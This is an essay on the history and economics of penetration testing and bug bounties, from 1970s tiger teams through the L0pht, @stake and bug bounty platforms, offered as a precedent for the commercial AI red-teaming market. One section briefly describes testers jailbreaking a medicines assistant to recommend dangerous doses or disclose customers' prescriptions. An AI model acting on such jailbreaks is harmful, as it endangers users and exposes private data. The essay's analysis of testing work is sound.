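# Penetration testing and bug bounties as a precedent for commercial AI red-teaming

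## What penetration testers, bug hunters and AI red-teamers are paid to do

Penetration testers attack a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find out how a real attacker could get in. Banks, governments and ordinary companies buy this service, usually by the day. Many of them also run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In the 2020s, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models or put them into products began to buy a similar service called AI red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its makers can correct it. Security testing is an obvious precedent for this newer market because it has been a commercial trade since the 1990s, long enough for buyers and sellers to have formed habits, some of them bad.

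Testing computers by attacking them is older than the commercial trade. In the 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once through separate terminals, and US defense officials worried that one user might read another's secrets. RAND, a research organization, attacked some of these early machines for the government (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). By the early 1970s, "tiger teams" were doing such work for the military. One of them, from the Air Force and the nonprofit contractor MITRE, attacked Multics, an operating system designed with security as a central goal. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Multics developer Van Vleck recalls that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper at a meeting. Honeywell, the manufacturer, then moved crucial security checks into the hardware of its next machines.

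In 1972 the Air Force paid a private consultancy to study computer security. In the resulting report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) was skeptical of tiger teams. Anderson granted that every known team had broken in, but the results depended heavily on who was on the team, and nobody could tell whether the flaws they found were the only ones. If a team ever failed, Anderson wrote, the most anyone could conclude was that the system's security was unknown, a problem that buyers of tests still have.

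### What a company buys when it buys a security test

Larkfield, an invented company, sells medicines online. Its website takes card payments, and its database holds prescriptions. The website has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the owner did not intend to allow. Under certain conditions, the page that shows customers their past orders will show them a stranger's.

The cheapest service Larkfield can buy is a vulnerability scan. Larkfield pays a scanning company a subscription and gives it a list of internet addresses to scan. Software then checks each machine against a catalog of known flaws and lists the matches, each with a severity rating. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US standards agency wrote for federal bodies in 2008, recommends regular scanning but warns that scanners raise many false alarms. They also rate each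 flaw separately, so they miss cases where several minor flaws add up to a serious one. The scan will probably miss the flaw in Larkfield's order page too, because it is in code that Larkfield wrote for itself and so isn't in any catalog.

A penetration test is an authorized, time-limited attempt to break in, and it ends in a report. The *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) from PCI SSC, the council that sets security standards for card payments, compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and a penetration test to picking the lock. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, compares the test to a health check that catches high blood pressure before it does harm. That is a fair description of the purpose, but the results of a penetration test depend more on who performs it than a blood pressure reading does.

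Larkfield first gives the testers written permission and a scope, which lists the systems, methods and dates the test allows. It may also give them user accounts and source code, or it may tell them almost nothing. Clients tend to prefer telling testers almost nothing because it feels more like a real attack. Scambray (2022), in *Pen Testing*, calls this probably the biggest misconception his company meets, since testers who can read the code waste less of the time the client is paying for.

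NIST divides the work that follows into discovery and attack. The testers map the systems and list what might be wrong with them, then try to exploit each suspected flaw to confirm that it exists. A successful attack often opens a new part of the network, and the testers go back to discovery from there. At the end, Larkfield gets a report that describes each flaw, rates the risk and recommends a repair. Larkfield is responsible for the repairs and can pay the testers to come back and check them.

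The price of a penetration test depends mostly on time. The UK government publishes suppliers' rates on the Digital Marketplace, an online catalog for public bodies. One supplier's *Services Rate Card* (2026) lists an eight-hour day of ordinary penetration testing at £1,200. Pentest Cyber asks £900 a day in its listing, *Penetration Testing*, and Pen Test Partners asks between £1,200 and £1,750. Twelve days at £1,200 would cost Larkfield £14,400.

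Twelve days is a realistic figure. Scambray mentions it as the kind of benchmark that Microsoft and other large organizations set. He explains that a client whose last two-week test found nothing can't tell whether the system is secure or the tester was lazy, so the number of days is the only measure of quality left. Anderson made the same complaint fifty years earlier. Scambray was a senior vice president at NCC Group, which sells these tests, so he had no commercial reason to make them sound hard to judge.

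A red-team exercise takes longer than a penetration test. Larkfield's directors set a goal, such as reaching the prescription database, and do not tell most of the staff about the exercise. The testers imitate a real intruder and try not to get caught, so the exercise tests the people who are supposed to notice an attack as well as the software. The testers then report how far they got and whether anyone saw them. The supplier that charges £1,200 a day for penetration testing charges £1,800 a day for red-teaming, though Larkfield might agree a fixed price for the whole project. Larkfield should perhaps not buy a red-team exercise, because LRQA's *Penetration testing*, a seller's own guide, recommends them for larger organizations that already have mature security.

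In a bug bounty, Larkfield publishes a standing offer to pay whoever is first to report a valid vulnerability, along with a scope and a table of rewards. It gives hunters permission to test the website, but nothing else to work with. Strangers search whenever they like, and one of them finds the faulty order page and reports it. Larkfield checks that the flaw is real, new and serious, a process called triage, and pays, say, £2,000. A second hunter who later reports the same flaw gets nothing, and neither does a third who searched for a month without success. The hunters therefore bear the risk of a fruitless search, which Larkfield bears when it pays a tester by the day.

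Sellers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Scambray calls "pen testing" poorly defined and notes that even professionals disagree about what counts. A supplier can therefore run a scan, tidy up the output and sell it as a penetration test. A buyer who only needs a document to satisfy a rule or a customer may not mind. The trade calls such work "checkbox testing".

### What changes when the product is an AI model

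Suppose Larkfield now adds an assistant to its website to answer questions about medicines. Larkfield rents the model behind it from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models.

AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model or product behave harmfully or insecurely, to find and fix weaknesses. Larkfield gives the testers access to the assistant and a list of things it must never do. The testers then try to get it to recommend a dangerous dose or disclose another customer's prescription. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The testers' report contains the exchanges that worked, with ratings of their severity and reliability, since a model can respond differently to the same words on another day.

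Companies like Larkfield buy AI red-teaming for a product, and frontier developers buy it for the underlying model. Some of the suppliers come from the security trade. The supplier with the £1,200 day rate also sells "AI penetration testing", at £1,600. Digital Marketplace's *Services Rate Card* (2024), apparently an earlier list from the same supplier, does not include that service. CREST, a professional body that accredits penetration testing firms, launched an accreditation for the security testing of AI systems in August 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*.

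AI and cybersecurity red teams differ considerably despite the shared name. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team attacking an AI component. The AI papers all left out the stage before the attack, when tester and client agree on the goals and the rules. Published papers are a poor guide to what consultants do under contract, and any paid job must involve some kind of agreement, but security testers treat the missing stage as the foundation of their work.

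A dangerous-capability evaluation instead tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, setting aside its safeguards. Evaluators might measure how much the model helps a novice with the steps toward a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a network without human help. They often work with a version that has few safeguards or none, because they can't measure ability when the model refuses. The result is an estimate of how capable the model is. A developer can use it to decide whether to release the model and how strong the safeguards need to be, but there may be no flaw to repair. Frontier developers buy these tests, but Larkfield never would. Some governments run their own at public expense.

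AI red-teaming has no public price lists like those for penetration tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers who let outsiders see non-public information usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### Who pays, and who is harmed by a miss

Each of these tests involves four roles: someone pays for it, someone's system is tested, someone reads the result, and someone is harmed if the testers miss a flaw. The same party can hold several of these roles.

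| Test | Who pays | Whose system | Who reads the result | Who is harmed by a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger team against Multics | The Air Force | Honeywell and MIT | The Air Force and the developers | The Air Force, which wanted to keep secrets on such machines |
| Penetration test | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield's managers, sometimes a client or regulator | Larkfield and its customers |
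| Bug bounty | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield and the hunter | Larkfield and its customers |
| AI red-teaming of the assistant | Larkfield | Larkfield and the model's developer | Larkfield's managers | Customers who follow bad advice, and Larkfield |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | The developer or a government | The developer | The developer, and the public if the results come out | Mostly people who have no dealings with the developer |

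In an ordinary penetration test, Larkfield holds the first three roles and part of the fourth. This can work well if Larkfield wants to know the truth, because it then pays for a hard test, reads about its flaws in private and fixes them. The arrangement goes wrong when the report is mainly for somebody else. If a hospital will not sign a contract until it has seen a test report, Larkfield gains from a report that lists few flaws, and the testing firm would like Larkfield's business again next year. They can produce such a report without lying, by agreeing on a narrow scope and a small number of days.

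The Air Force was in a better position when it paid for the attack on Multics. Other people had built most of the system, but the secrets at risk were the Air Force's own, so a gentle test would have done it no good.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are at the other end of the range. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, while the outsiders who bear the risks have little ability to scrutinize those assessments. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, so they know these contracts from the inside but also stand to gain from more demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues still want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

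Sinha and colleagues observe that cybersecurity red teams mainly look for harm to the organization itself, such as lost money or reputation, whereas AI models can hurt people well outside it. Larkfield loses business if its database leaks, so it has some selfish reason to pay for a proper test. A developer whose model helps a stranger attack a hospital may also suffer, through lawsuits or new laws, but much less than the hospital does.

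AI testing shares only some of the conditions that shaped the security market. Payment by the day looks likely to carry over, because it arose when buyers could not see how hard testers had looked, and buyers of AI tests cannot see that either. Bounties are less certain to carry over. Larkfield can afford to promise £2,000 for a faulty page partly because it will repair the page and never pay for that flaw again, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known repair.

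## How volunteer hackers became consultants and paid bug finders

Many of the first people to specialize in penetration testing had taught themselves to hack in the 1990s, when hardly anyone paid them to find flaws. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats*, a 2022 history that draws on dozens of interviews, they became employable by publishing the flaws they found and by working on their public image, partly through stunts. Adam Shostack, a security specialist who was around for much of this period, vouched for the history on the Shostack + Friends Blog, with one small correction about early work against surveillance.

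### Publishing flaws for nothing

At the start of the decade, hackers who found a flaw could report it to CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passed reports on to vendors. Chris Wysopal, who hacked under the name Weld Pond, remembers reports disappearing there. In The BlueHat Podcast's *BlueHat 2024 Day 1 Keynote* (2024), he recalls that vendors would first ask whether any customers knew about a flaw, and that nothing happened if none did. Other vendors fixed flaws without announcing it, so customers didn't know they needed to install anything.

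On November 5, 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security holes. CERT's advisories tended to be vague, whereas people on Bugtraq posted the details. *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of Goerzen and Coleman's history, quotes the first reply in the list's archive, in which a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the previous poster for leaving out the "legal noise". People writing from NASA and MITRE addresses were soon discussing flaws with hackers they would probably never have met otherwise.

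Bugtraq became the main venue for full disclosure, the practice of publishing the details of a vulnerability whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Supporters argued that criminals often knew about the flaws already, so publication mostly helped the administrators who had to defend against them. They also argued that vendors had to respond to a flaw once all their customers could read about it. Opponents replied that the details helped attackers who had not known them, and some called the pressure on vendors extortion.

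Researchers who published flaws and vendors who objected both had a point. OODA Loop describes a Pakistani researcher who found a very simple way to take over accounts on Passport, Microsoft's login service. He could not get the flaw fixed until he posted it to a public mailing list. Within days Microsoft acknowledged that 200 million accounts had been open to hijacking, shut the service down and fixed the flaw. But everyone on the list could read how to hijack an account before the fix was ready. In 2001, after a run of damaging worms, a Microsoft security manager complained in an essay that published attack code made worms easier to write. Wysopal disliked the essay at the time but now says the manager was right about the code.

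Full disclosure also let hackers build reputations that strangers could check. Anyone could read a post on Bugtraq, test its claims and judge the hacker's skill. One hacker told Goerzen and Coleman that he began using his real name because he wanted a career in the industry and needed credit for his work. But a penetration tester's best work is usually in a confidential report that the next client never sees, so the market that grew out of Bugtraq lost one of the better ways to tell good testers from bad ones.

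Microsoft took more criticism than any other vendor. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free software developer, released a program that exposed a weakness in how Windows NT protected passwords. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw and advised customers to protect their administrator accounts. That summer, at Black Hat, a new conference for security professionals, a hacker called Hobbit listed problems with Microsoft's products, and one of the company's senior engineers interrupted him from the audience. Microsoft staff then had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's loudest critics. The marketing director for Windows NT told a trade newspaper that hackers did a service. One of the guests, Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, told the same newspaper that he had nearly walked out after seven minutes.

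The attacks continued for several more years, some of them staged as theater. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company began to hire people from the hacker scene. One of them, Window Snyder, started a conference called BlueHat where hackers could address Microsoft's engineers. Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' campaign much of the credit for these changes. The worms probably contributed too, since they cost Microsoft's customers far more than bad publicity did. Reporting flaws had also become a way to get work. Microsoft (2012) wrote that many of its penetration-testing contracts at the time had begun with researchers who showed their talent by reporting issues.

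### The L0pht tries to cover its rent

The L0pht, a hacker group in Boston, tried to turn its hobby into a business earlier than most. It began in 1992. In *We Got to Be Cool About This* (Fisher, 2018), the first part of an oral history, founders recall that their apartments had filled up with old computers from flea markets and dumpsters. They rented a loft and shared it with their wives, who made hats in one half. When the hat business closed, the founders invited more hackers to share the rent. One was Joe Grand, known as Kingpin, who was still in high school. He recalls in the second part, *Microsoft Was Freaking Out* (Fisher, 2018), that his parents paid his share, about $50 a month.

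The members had day jobs, but they wanted the L0pht to cover its costs and eventually pay them. The third part of Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2018) lists some of what they tried. They charged $10 for an email account with a L0pht address, and sold T-shirts and kits for decoding pager messages. Cris Thomas, known as Space Rogue, got up before dawn to collect links for a news site that could carry advertisements. Their best-known product was L0phtCrack, which tested whether Windows passwords were easy to guess. Mudge had written the first version in about a day, while ill, to check the passwords at his workplace. The group charged around $20 regardless of the customer's size, and Mudge thinks the entire US Air Force bought a single license.

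Consulting paid the L0pht better, when it could get the work. *LOpht in Transition* (Fitzgerald, 2007) reports that the group gained a corporate client it could boast about when Marcus Ranum's company, NFR, which made software for detecting intruders, hired it to review code and write parts of the product. Ranum later said that the group had changed the industry for the worse, because its imitators used flaws almost as blackmail. In May 1998, members testified under their hacker names before a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. They became famous, but they still could not pay everyone a salary. Wysopal attributes this to the group being "techno nerds" who had no idea how to run sales or marketing.

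By late 1998 the L0pht was looking for investors, and one possible partner was Cambridge Technology Partners, a large consulting company nearby. Mudge doubted that its executives knew what they would be getting, so he suggested that the L0pht demonstrate its work with a full penetration test of the company. If the executives didn't like what they saw, they would pay about $5,000 and keep the report.

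The members tell the rest of the story in the last part of the oral history, also published by Decipher. The company signed legal agreements that allowed the test. Kingpin got into the executives' voicemail, including that of the vice president who was leading the negotiations. The hackers heard him complain that they wanted a Winnebago, which they had put on their equipment list in imitation of the film *Sneakers*. Kingpin, one of the group's two hardware specialists, also heard him wonder whether the deal really needed those two. The hackers learned the most the company would pay and turned down its lower offers. They presented their findings to the executives in person. Mudge says the executives took about five minutes to understand what had happened, and that the company never talked to the group again.

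The test showed off the L0pht's skill about as well as it could have, but it was terrible consulting. The L0pht had permission to attack the company, but nobody seems to have thought about whether that permission should cover the messages of the people they were negotiating with. A modern scope would probably exclude those messages, and a careful client would not hire a tester with so much to gain from reading them. Wysopal's own lesson is that a company should not let people test its network while it is negotiating with them.

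### What the investors bought

The L0pht found another partner in @stake, a new security consultancy. @Stake (2000) announced the merger on January 6, 2000, along with more than $10 million in funding from Battery Ventures, a venture capital firm. Mudge became vice president of research and development. The other executives came from more conventional companies, including the computer maker Compaq and the research company Forrester.

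The announcement called @stake the industry's only independent security services provider, meaning that it had nothing else to sell. According to Wysopal, a security consultant in 2000 usually worked either for an accounting firm, which assessed clients against a checklist, or for a manufacturer that wanted to sell them more equipment. @stake would attack a client's systems as an intruder might and explain how to repair them. This was an improvement, but buyers were nervous at first. Computerworld's *Hackers Are Your Friends* (2000) found that, a month after the launch, no major company would say it had hired @stake's hackers.

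Fitzgerald reports that @stake told the L0pht it could continue its research. The members had hoped to do all day what they had been doing in the evenings, but Wysopal admits this may have been wishful thinking, because almost nobody paid for research then. Clients paid a couple of hundred dollars an hour and expected something in return. Only research that helped the consulting business survived. The consultants had to study new technology such as Wi-Fi before they could test it for a client, and publishing an advisory earned the firm some credit. Kingpin had a well-funded hardware laboratory, but he says the company never worked out how to make money from his work there.

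The investors also wanted experienced managers and brought in a chief executive from outside. He soon fired Space Rogue, who believes the new boss needed a dramatic gesture to show who was in charge. Kingpin still apologizes to Space Rogue because the rest of the group did not fight the firing. These are old friends' recollections from eighteen years later, and the chief executive might well explain the dismissal differently. But the members agree that they stopped acting as a group, and Kingpin says they left as individuals.

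Even so, @stake's consultants did some of the most useful work of their careers there, much of it for Microsoft. After Gates's announcement, Microsoft hired a rival firm, Foundstone, to help its developers. According to Wysopal, Foundstone lost the job because its consultants kept wearing polo shirts with the company's name on them. @stake took over and helped to secure IIS 6, a complete rewrite of Microsoft's web server. Its consultants worked out with the designers how someone might attack the product, which is called threat modeling. They also found bugs with a new program that bombarded the server with malformed input. As contractors, they could look for flaws before the product went on sale and teach Microsoft's developers to do the same, instead of using Bugtraq to embarrass the company into fixing one flaw at a time.

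### Why @stake parted with Dan Geer

Microsoft was a good customer of @stake, so the firm had reason to keep it happy. On September 24, 2003, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) criticized Microsoft's dominance of the software market. It argued that when nearly everyone runs the same software, a single attack can work nearly everywhere. The paper listed its first author, Dan Geer, as @stake's chief technical officer.

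A day later @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there and that his last day had been Tuesday, the day before the paper came out. But on Wednesday Geer had joined a conference call with reporters as an @stake employee, while making clear that the opinions were his own. Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, quotes his complaint that the company's statements could not all be true. @stake had explained that the report's values and opinions were not in line with its own. On Bugtraq, Kobly (2003), in *@Stake pulls pin on Geer*, contrasted this explanation with the company's research page, where @stake promised to take things apart and share what it learned with the world.

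Both @stake and Microsoft denied that Microsoft had asked for Geer's dismissal, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. Fisher's *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (2003) quoted an @stake spokeswoman as saying "Absolutely not". But Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) reported that @stake earned a large share of its income from Microsoft. It also quoted an @stake official, who would not be named, as saying that the dismissal was about "ethics and respect for clients", not the report's content. If that is true, Microsoft had no need to ask. Geer made the same point when he said that a powerful company is less likely to have to pick up the phone.

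@stake had some reason to object, as many employers would have. Geer was a senior officer of the company, and he had published his attack on Microsoft, an @stake client, through a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle. Wysopal, who by then ran research and development at @stake, agreed publicly that diversity helps security but thought the paper one-sided. Nobody accused @stake of going easy on Microsoft in a test. The episode is therefore good evidence about what consultants can safely say in public, but only weak evidence about what they tell clients in private.

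The pressure also affected academics. Geer had asked nine to sign the paper and all declined, though most presumably had tenure. He remarked that they enjoyed "the free speech benefits of tenure but not necessarily those of funding". A firm that tests frontier AI models has only a handful of possible large clients, so its staff have at least as much reason to be careful.

In September 2004 Symantec, which sold security products, agreed to buy @stake for an undisclosed sum. Bekker (2004), in *Symantec to Buy Security Firm @stake*, noted that Symantec's competitor McAfee had bought Foundstone the month before for $86 million. By then @stake had 115 employees, but almost all the L0pht members had left. Fisher (2004), in *Symantec Buys Security Consulting Pioneer @stake*, reported that many former employees attributed the departures to the stiffer atmosphere and their mixed feelings about working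 for large vendors such as Microsoft. But Dave Aitel, who had left to start his own company, said that @stake had always been a consulting company, and that working for Symantec would differ mainly in having better benefits.

### How a flaw got a price

Paying hackers for each flaw they found was an older idea than paying them for their time, as consultancies did, but it took much longer to catch on. On October 10, 1995, Netscape (1995) announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test version of its new web browser. It offered $1,000 for a severe security flaw and a choice of company merchandise for lesser bugs, according to Associated Press' *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*. Netscape wanted the public to find the flaws before it released the finished product. Hardly any vendors copied the idea for nearly a decade.

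Microsoft offered hackers fixes and public credit, but no cash, for giving up the choice of when to publish flaws. In about 1998 it wrote to the L0pht, proposing that the group report flaws to Microsoft before publishing them. Microsoft would fix the flaws and say when it had done so, and the L0pht could then publish whatever it liked. Today people call this coordinated disclosure. Microsoft also began to thank finders by name in its security bulletins. Wysopal says this made a great difference at @stake, because he could tell the chief executive that Microsoft would publicly credit the firm for its findings. The L0pht's members disagree about when they accepted the proposal. Wysopal says the group went on surprising vendors until 2000, while Paul Nash, another member, insists that they always waited for the fix.

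In 2002 iDefense, a company that sold security information to subscribers, began paying hackers for flaws they found in other companies' software. It reported each flaw to the vendor and told its subscribers about it before the public knew. The subscribers were paying for a head start, which would be worthless if the hacker also posted the flaw to Bugtraq. So the hacker had to let iDefense decide who found out and when.

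iDefense recruited its hackers from the place where they had been working for free. Fisher (2021), in *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, interviewed Pedram Amini, who received one of the emails that the company sent to people who had published advisories on Bugtraq and a similar list. He was still a student, and he asked who was checking the submissions. Nobody was, so he became the first person to do it. Some hackers sent in junk to see what would happen, and iDefense paid anyway, because it wanted to show that it was serious. Eventually better reports arrived.

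Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, started its own program in 2004 and paid $500 for a critical flaw. It wanted more people to attack its software than it could afford to hire. The payments annoyed some contributors, since volunteers who wrote new features for Mozilla got nothing. Lucas Adamski, then a security director there, replied that an underground market would certainly pay for a flaw, while nobody would pay a stranger for an unsolicited feature. He reckoned that underground buyers might offer $10,000 or $100,000, but they expected a working attack, which takes much longer to build than a report, and they expected the seller to keep it from everyone else. Mozilla asked for less, and people could sell to it with a clear conscience.

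The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which the network equipment company 3Com founded in 2005, worked much like iDefense. 3Com owned TippingPoint, whose equipment blocked attacks on its customers' networks, so buying a flaw let it protect those customers while the vendor was still working on a repair. Gorenc (2020), in *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative*, writes that ZDI published one advisory in its first year and more than 7,500 over fifteen years. ZDI also set vendors a deadline, and in 2011, for the first time, it published a flaw because the vendor had missed that deadline. Gorenc says that such pressure helped to bring vendors' response times down from over 180 days to under 120. These are ZDI's own figures, but they make sense, because ZDI had kept the threat of full disclosure, though a company now decided when to carry it out.

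Most vendors still paid nothing, and by 2009 some hackers were tired of reporting flaws for free. Charlie Miller had once prepared attacks on two flaws in Apple's Safari browser for Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, but then learned that he could win only one prize. He saw little point in giving Apple the other flaw for free, so he kept it for a year and won the next contest with it. During that year, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it against Safari's users.

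At a conference in Vancouver in 2009, Miller told the audience that there would be "No More Free Bugs", while his friends Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up the slogan on a piece of cardboard. They complained that vendors paid their own employees to do what outsiders did for nothing. People soon called them extortionists. Miller says that many hackers did stop reporting flaws, but after nine months he and Dai Zovi concluded that the protest had failed. The vendors were delighted, because they had fewer reports to deal with and fewer fixes to publish, which made their software appear more secure.

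The protest failed because vendors did not miss the reports, since their customers could not see flaws that nobody had reported. A company can get away with a shallow penetration test for the same reason. The failure also suggests that testers cannot easily raise standards by withholding their work. Buyers have to want to learn about their flaws, or somebody has to require them to pay for testing that finds them.

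Vendors began to pay for bug reports in the following years, Google in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013, though the protest may have had little to do with it. A vendor with its own program heard about flaws directly, without first having to share them with a broker's customers or work to a broker's deadline. In return for payment, hunters usually had to accept the vendor's rules about publication. In 2012 HackerOne and Bugcrowd began running programs for other companies, so clients no longer had to find hackers and sort their reports themselves. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how a few such platforms have come to organize more and more disclosure and make their money as intermediaries. Gorenc observes that offering money for bug reports brings them in, and some vendors were unprepared for the response.

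Microsoft also paid for ideas. ZDI's own researchers found a way around new defenses in Internet Explorer, and Microsoft awarded them $125,000, which went to charity. Microsoft then decided to leave some of the problems they had reported unfixed, and ZDI made those public. An individual hunter who depended on Microsoft for the next reward might have kept quiet.

When Wysopal went to testify in the Senate in 1998, he half wondered whether the government would take the L0pht to a secret prison. In 2016, the US Department of Defense started its own bounty, Hack the Pentagon, which invited hackers who registered with it to attack some of its public websites.

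### Was it a good bargain?

Plenty of hackers thought that the L0pht had sold out. In the early 2000s some of them started breaking into the computers of hackers who had turned professional. Goerzen and Coleman write in *Hacking Security* that this happened so often that the professionals began to treat it as a rite of passage. They credit the hackers of the 1990s with winning real protection for ordinary users, but think that those who joined the industry "lost their oppositional edge". Security then came to mean whatever clients would pay for. For example, a company might hire someone to look for technical flaws, but not to ask whether its product helped people harass each other.

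The loss of public knowledge is easier to identify. In 2001 Microsoft and several security firms, including @stake, planned to restrict the details of how published flaws worked. The Register's *MS throttles research to conceal SW bugs* (2001) predicted that this would make people less secure. Bounties took the restriction further. *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens's study based on interviews with hunters, is mainly about their insecure working lives. But Stevens, announcing the study in *Report Launch*, also described an industry that "encloses flaws". Every programmer who read about a flaw on Bugtraq could learn from it. If a hunter sells the same flaw to a company that keeps its reports private, that company learns from it, but its competitors may go on making the same mistake.

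But the old arrangement was dangerous for the people doing the work. Silicon Graphics fired Dan Farmer for releasing a free tool that scanned networks for weaknesses, a kind of product that many companies now sell. Intel fired Randal Schwartz after he tested the strength of passwords on a system he administered, and he also faced a felony charge. A signed contract or a bounty's published scope gives testers the permission that Schwartz lacked. Katie Moussouris, who knew the L0pht as a teenager and later worked at @stake and Microsoft, can understand why people mourn the purity of the old hacking. She also points out that many people have since made a living from it, first in penetration testing and then in bounties. Few of them could have afforded to work for free.

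It is harder to say how much credit the market deserves for the fact that vendors now fix their flaws. Microsoft hired its critics only after they had embarrassed it for free for years, so the market seems to have depended on pressure that it later weakened. The bargain still looks good for the hackers and most users, provided that someone can publish a flaw when the vendor does nothing about it. ZDI's rules allow it to publish in that case, whereas the client of an ordinary penetration test usually decides whether anything is published.

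## How bug bounty platforms pay for reports and filter them

A company that opens a bug bounty lets anyone send it reports. Someone has to read them, and most are wrong. HackerOne, Bugcrowd and their competitors make money partly by attracting bug hunters and partly by handling their reports. This worked tolerably well when a plausible report took hours to write. Since 2025, AI has cut that to minutes, and several well-known programs have stopped paying for reports or stopped accepting them.

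### From submission to payment

Suppose Larkfield runs its bounty on a platform. A hunter notices the faulty order page and fills in a form describing the flaw, how to reproduce it and how much harm it could do. For now, only the hunter, the platform and Larkfield can see the report.

Larkfield's developers can then triage the report themselves, or Larkfield can pay the platform's staff to try the hunter's steps and pass on only the reports they can reproduce. Outsiders rarely see this stage. The exception is curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations, whose maintainers publish most reports once they have dealt with them, including wrong ones. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, described their process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). His security team had seven members, and one of them usually answered a new report within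 an hour. Several then discussed it for anything from a few hours to several days.

The curl project rejected most of the reports submitted to its bug bounty. After six years of paying bounties, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (posting as bagder), counted 520 reports, of which 78 described real vulnerabilities, 104 described ordinary bugs, and 338 described neither.

Some of the decisions were hard. In March 2022 a hunter reported that a malicious server could send curl into an endless loop. The bug was real, but any server can keep a program waiting by sending it nothing, and the only applications seriously affected were those that already allowed endless transfers because they had set no time limit. Stenberg wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that he had decided to treat it as a bug and not a vulnerability. The hunter disagreed. Only vulnerabilities earned a reward, so the hunter had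 a financial interest in the decision.

If the flaw is real, Larkfield has to check whether anyone has already reported it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Google link reports that stem from the same underlying problem. One report can also contain several bugs, though most contain none. Hunters cannot see one another's reports, so a hunter who is paid nothing because someone else reported the flaw first usually has to take the client's word for it.

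The severity rating then largely determines the payment. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, and its reviewers adjust the amount for factors such as how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how good the report is. Hunters want a high rating, and Stenberg (2026) remarks in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it is basically unheard of for a hunter to understate a problem. The client, who decides the rating, would often prefer a low one.

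Larkfield pays the £2,000 through the platform. The New York Times reported in 2015 that HackerOne charged clients a 20% commission on top of each bounty, which would be another £400. Platforms also sell subscriptions and triage. A platform on these terms earns commission on good reports and also benefits from bad ones, because they are the main reason a client would pay someone else to do the triage.

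Larkfield fixes the page and decides whether to allow disclosure of the flaw. curl publishes an advisory for every confirmed vulnerability, which the hunter can show as evidence of their work, but Larkfield would probably prefer to keep the flaw private. A hunter who published without permission would break the program's rules and might lose the reward and access to the platform.

### What a hunter can expect to earn

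A hunter who is wondering whether to look at Larkfield's website can do a simple sum:

expected return = (chance the report is valid × chance it is first × bounty) − cost of the work

Suppose a serious flaw takes ten hours to find and write up, and the hunter values an hour at £25. Larkfield has a 40% chance of accepting the report, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else reported the flaw first. With a £2,000 bounty, the expected return is 0.4 × 0.5 × £2,000, minus £250 for the hunter's time, which leaves £150.

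Suppose Larkfield pays £200 for a minor flaw, which takes an hour. Minor flaws are easier to be sure about, so the chance of acceptance is 60%, and the chance of being first is again 50%. The hunter can expect £60 minus £25, or £35. Ten hours of minor flaws are worth £350, more than twice as much as ten hours spent on the serious one. I made these numbers up, but hunters do have an incentive to look for quick finds whenever the bounty for a serious flaw doesn't grow as fast as the work and the risk.

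A hunter's expected return falls as a program gets older. If other hunters find the easier flaws over the next year, and the chance of being first with a serious one halves, the hunter can expect to lose £50 on it and should look elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found a similar pattern in real programs. A hunter could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one program, and new programs drew hunters away from old ones. The chance of finding a bug fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so at ten months it was about 40% of its level at one month. Later bugs earned more on average, but evidently not enough to keep hunters from leaving.

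If reports dwindle after a few months, Larkfield could easily misread the decline. The website may have become safer, or the hunters may have moved to a newer program. Anderson had the same problem with tiger teams.

Few people can earn a living from bounties. The Google data cover 957 bugs found by 487 hunters in the company's main program and its cloud program during 2023 and 2024, or about two bugs each over two years. Before Google raised its rewards in July 2024, a bug it rated high or critical earned $2,292 on average. A small group found far more bugs than the rest. Wang and colleagues think the hunters fall into two groups, professionals who depend on the money and people who come across a flaw while using Google's products for something else.

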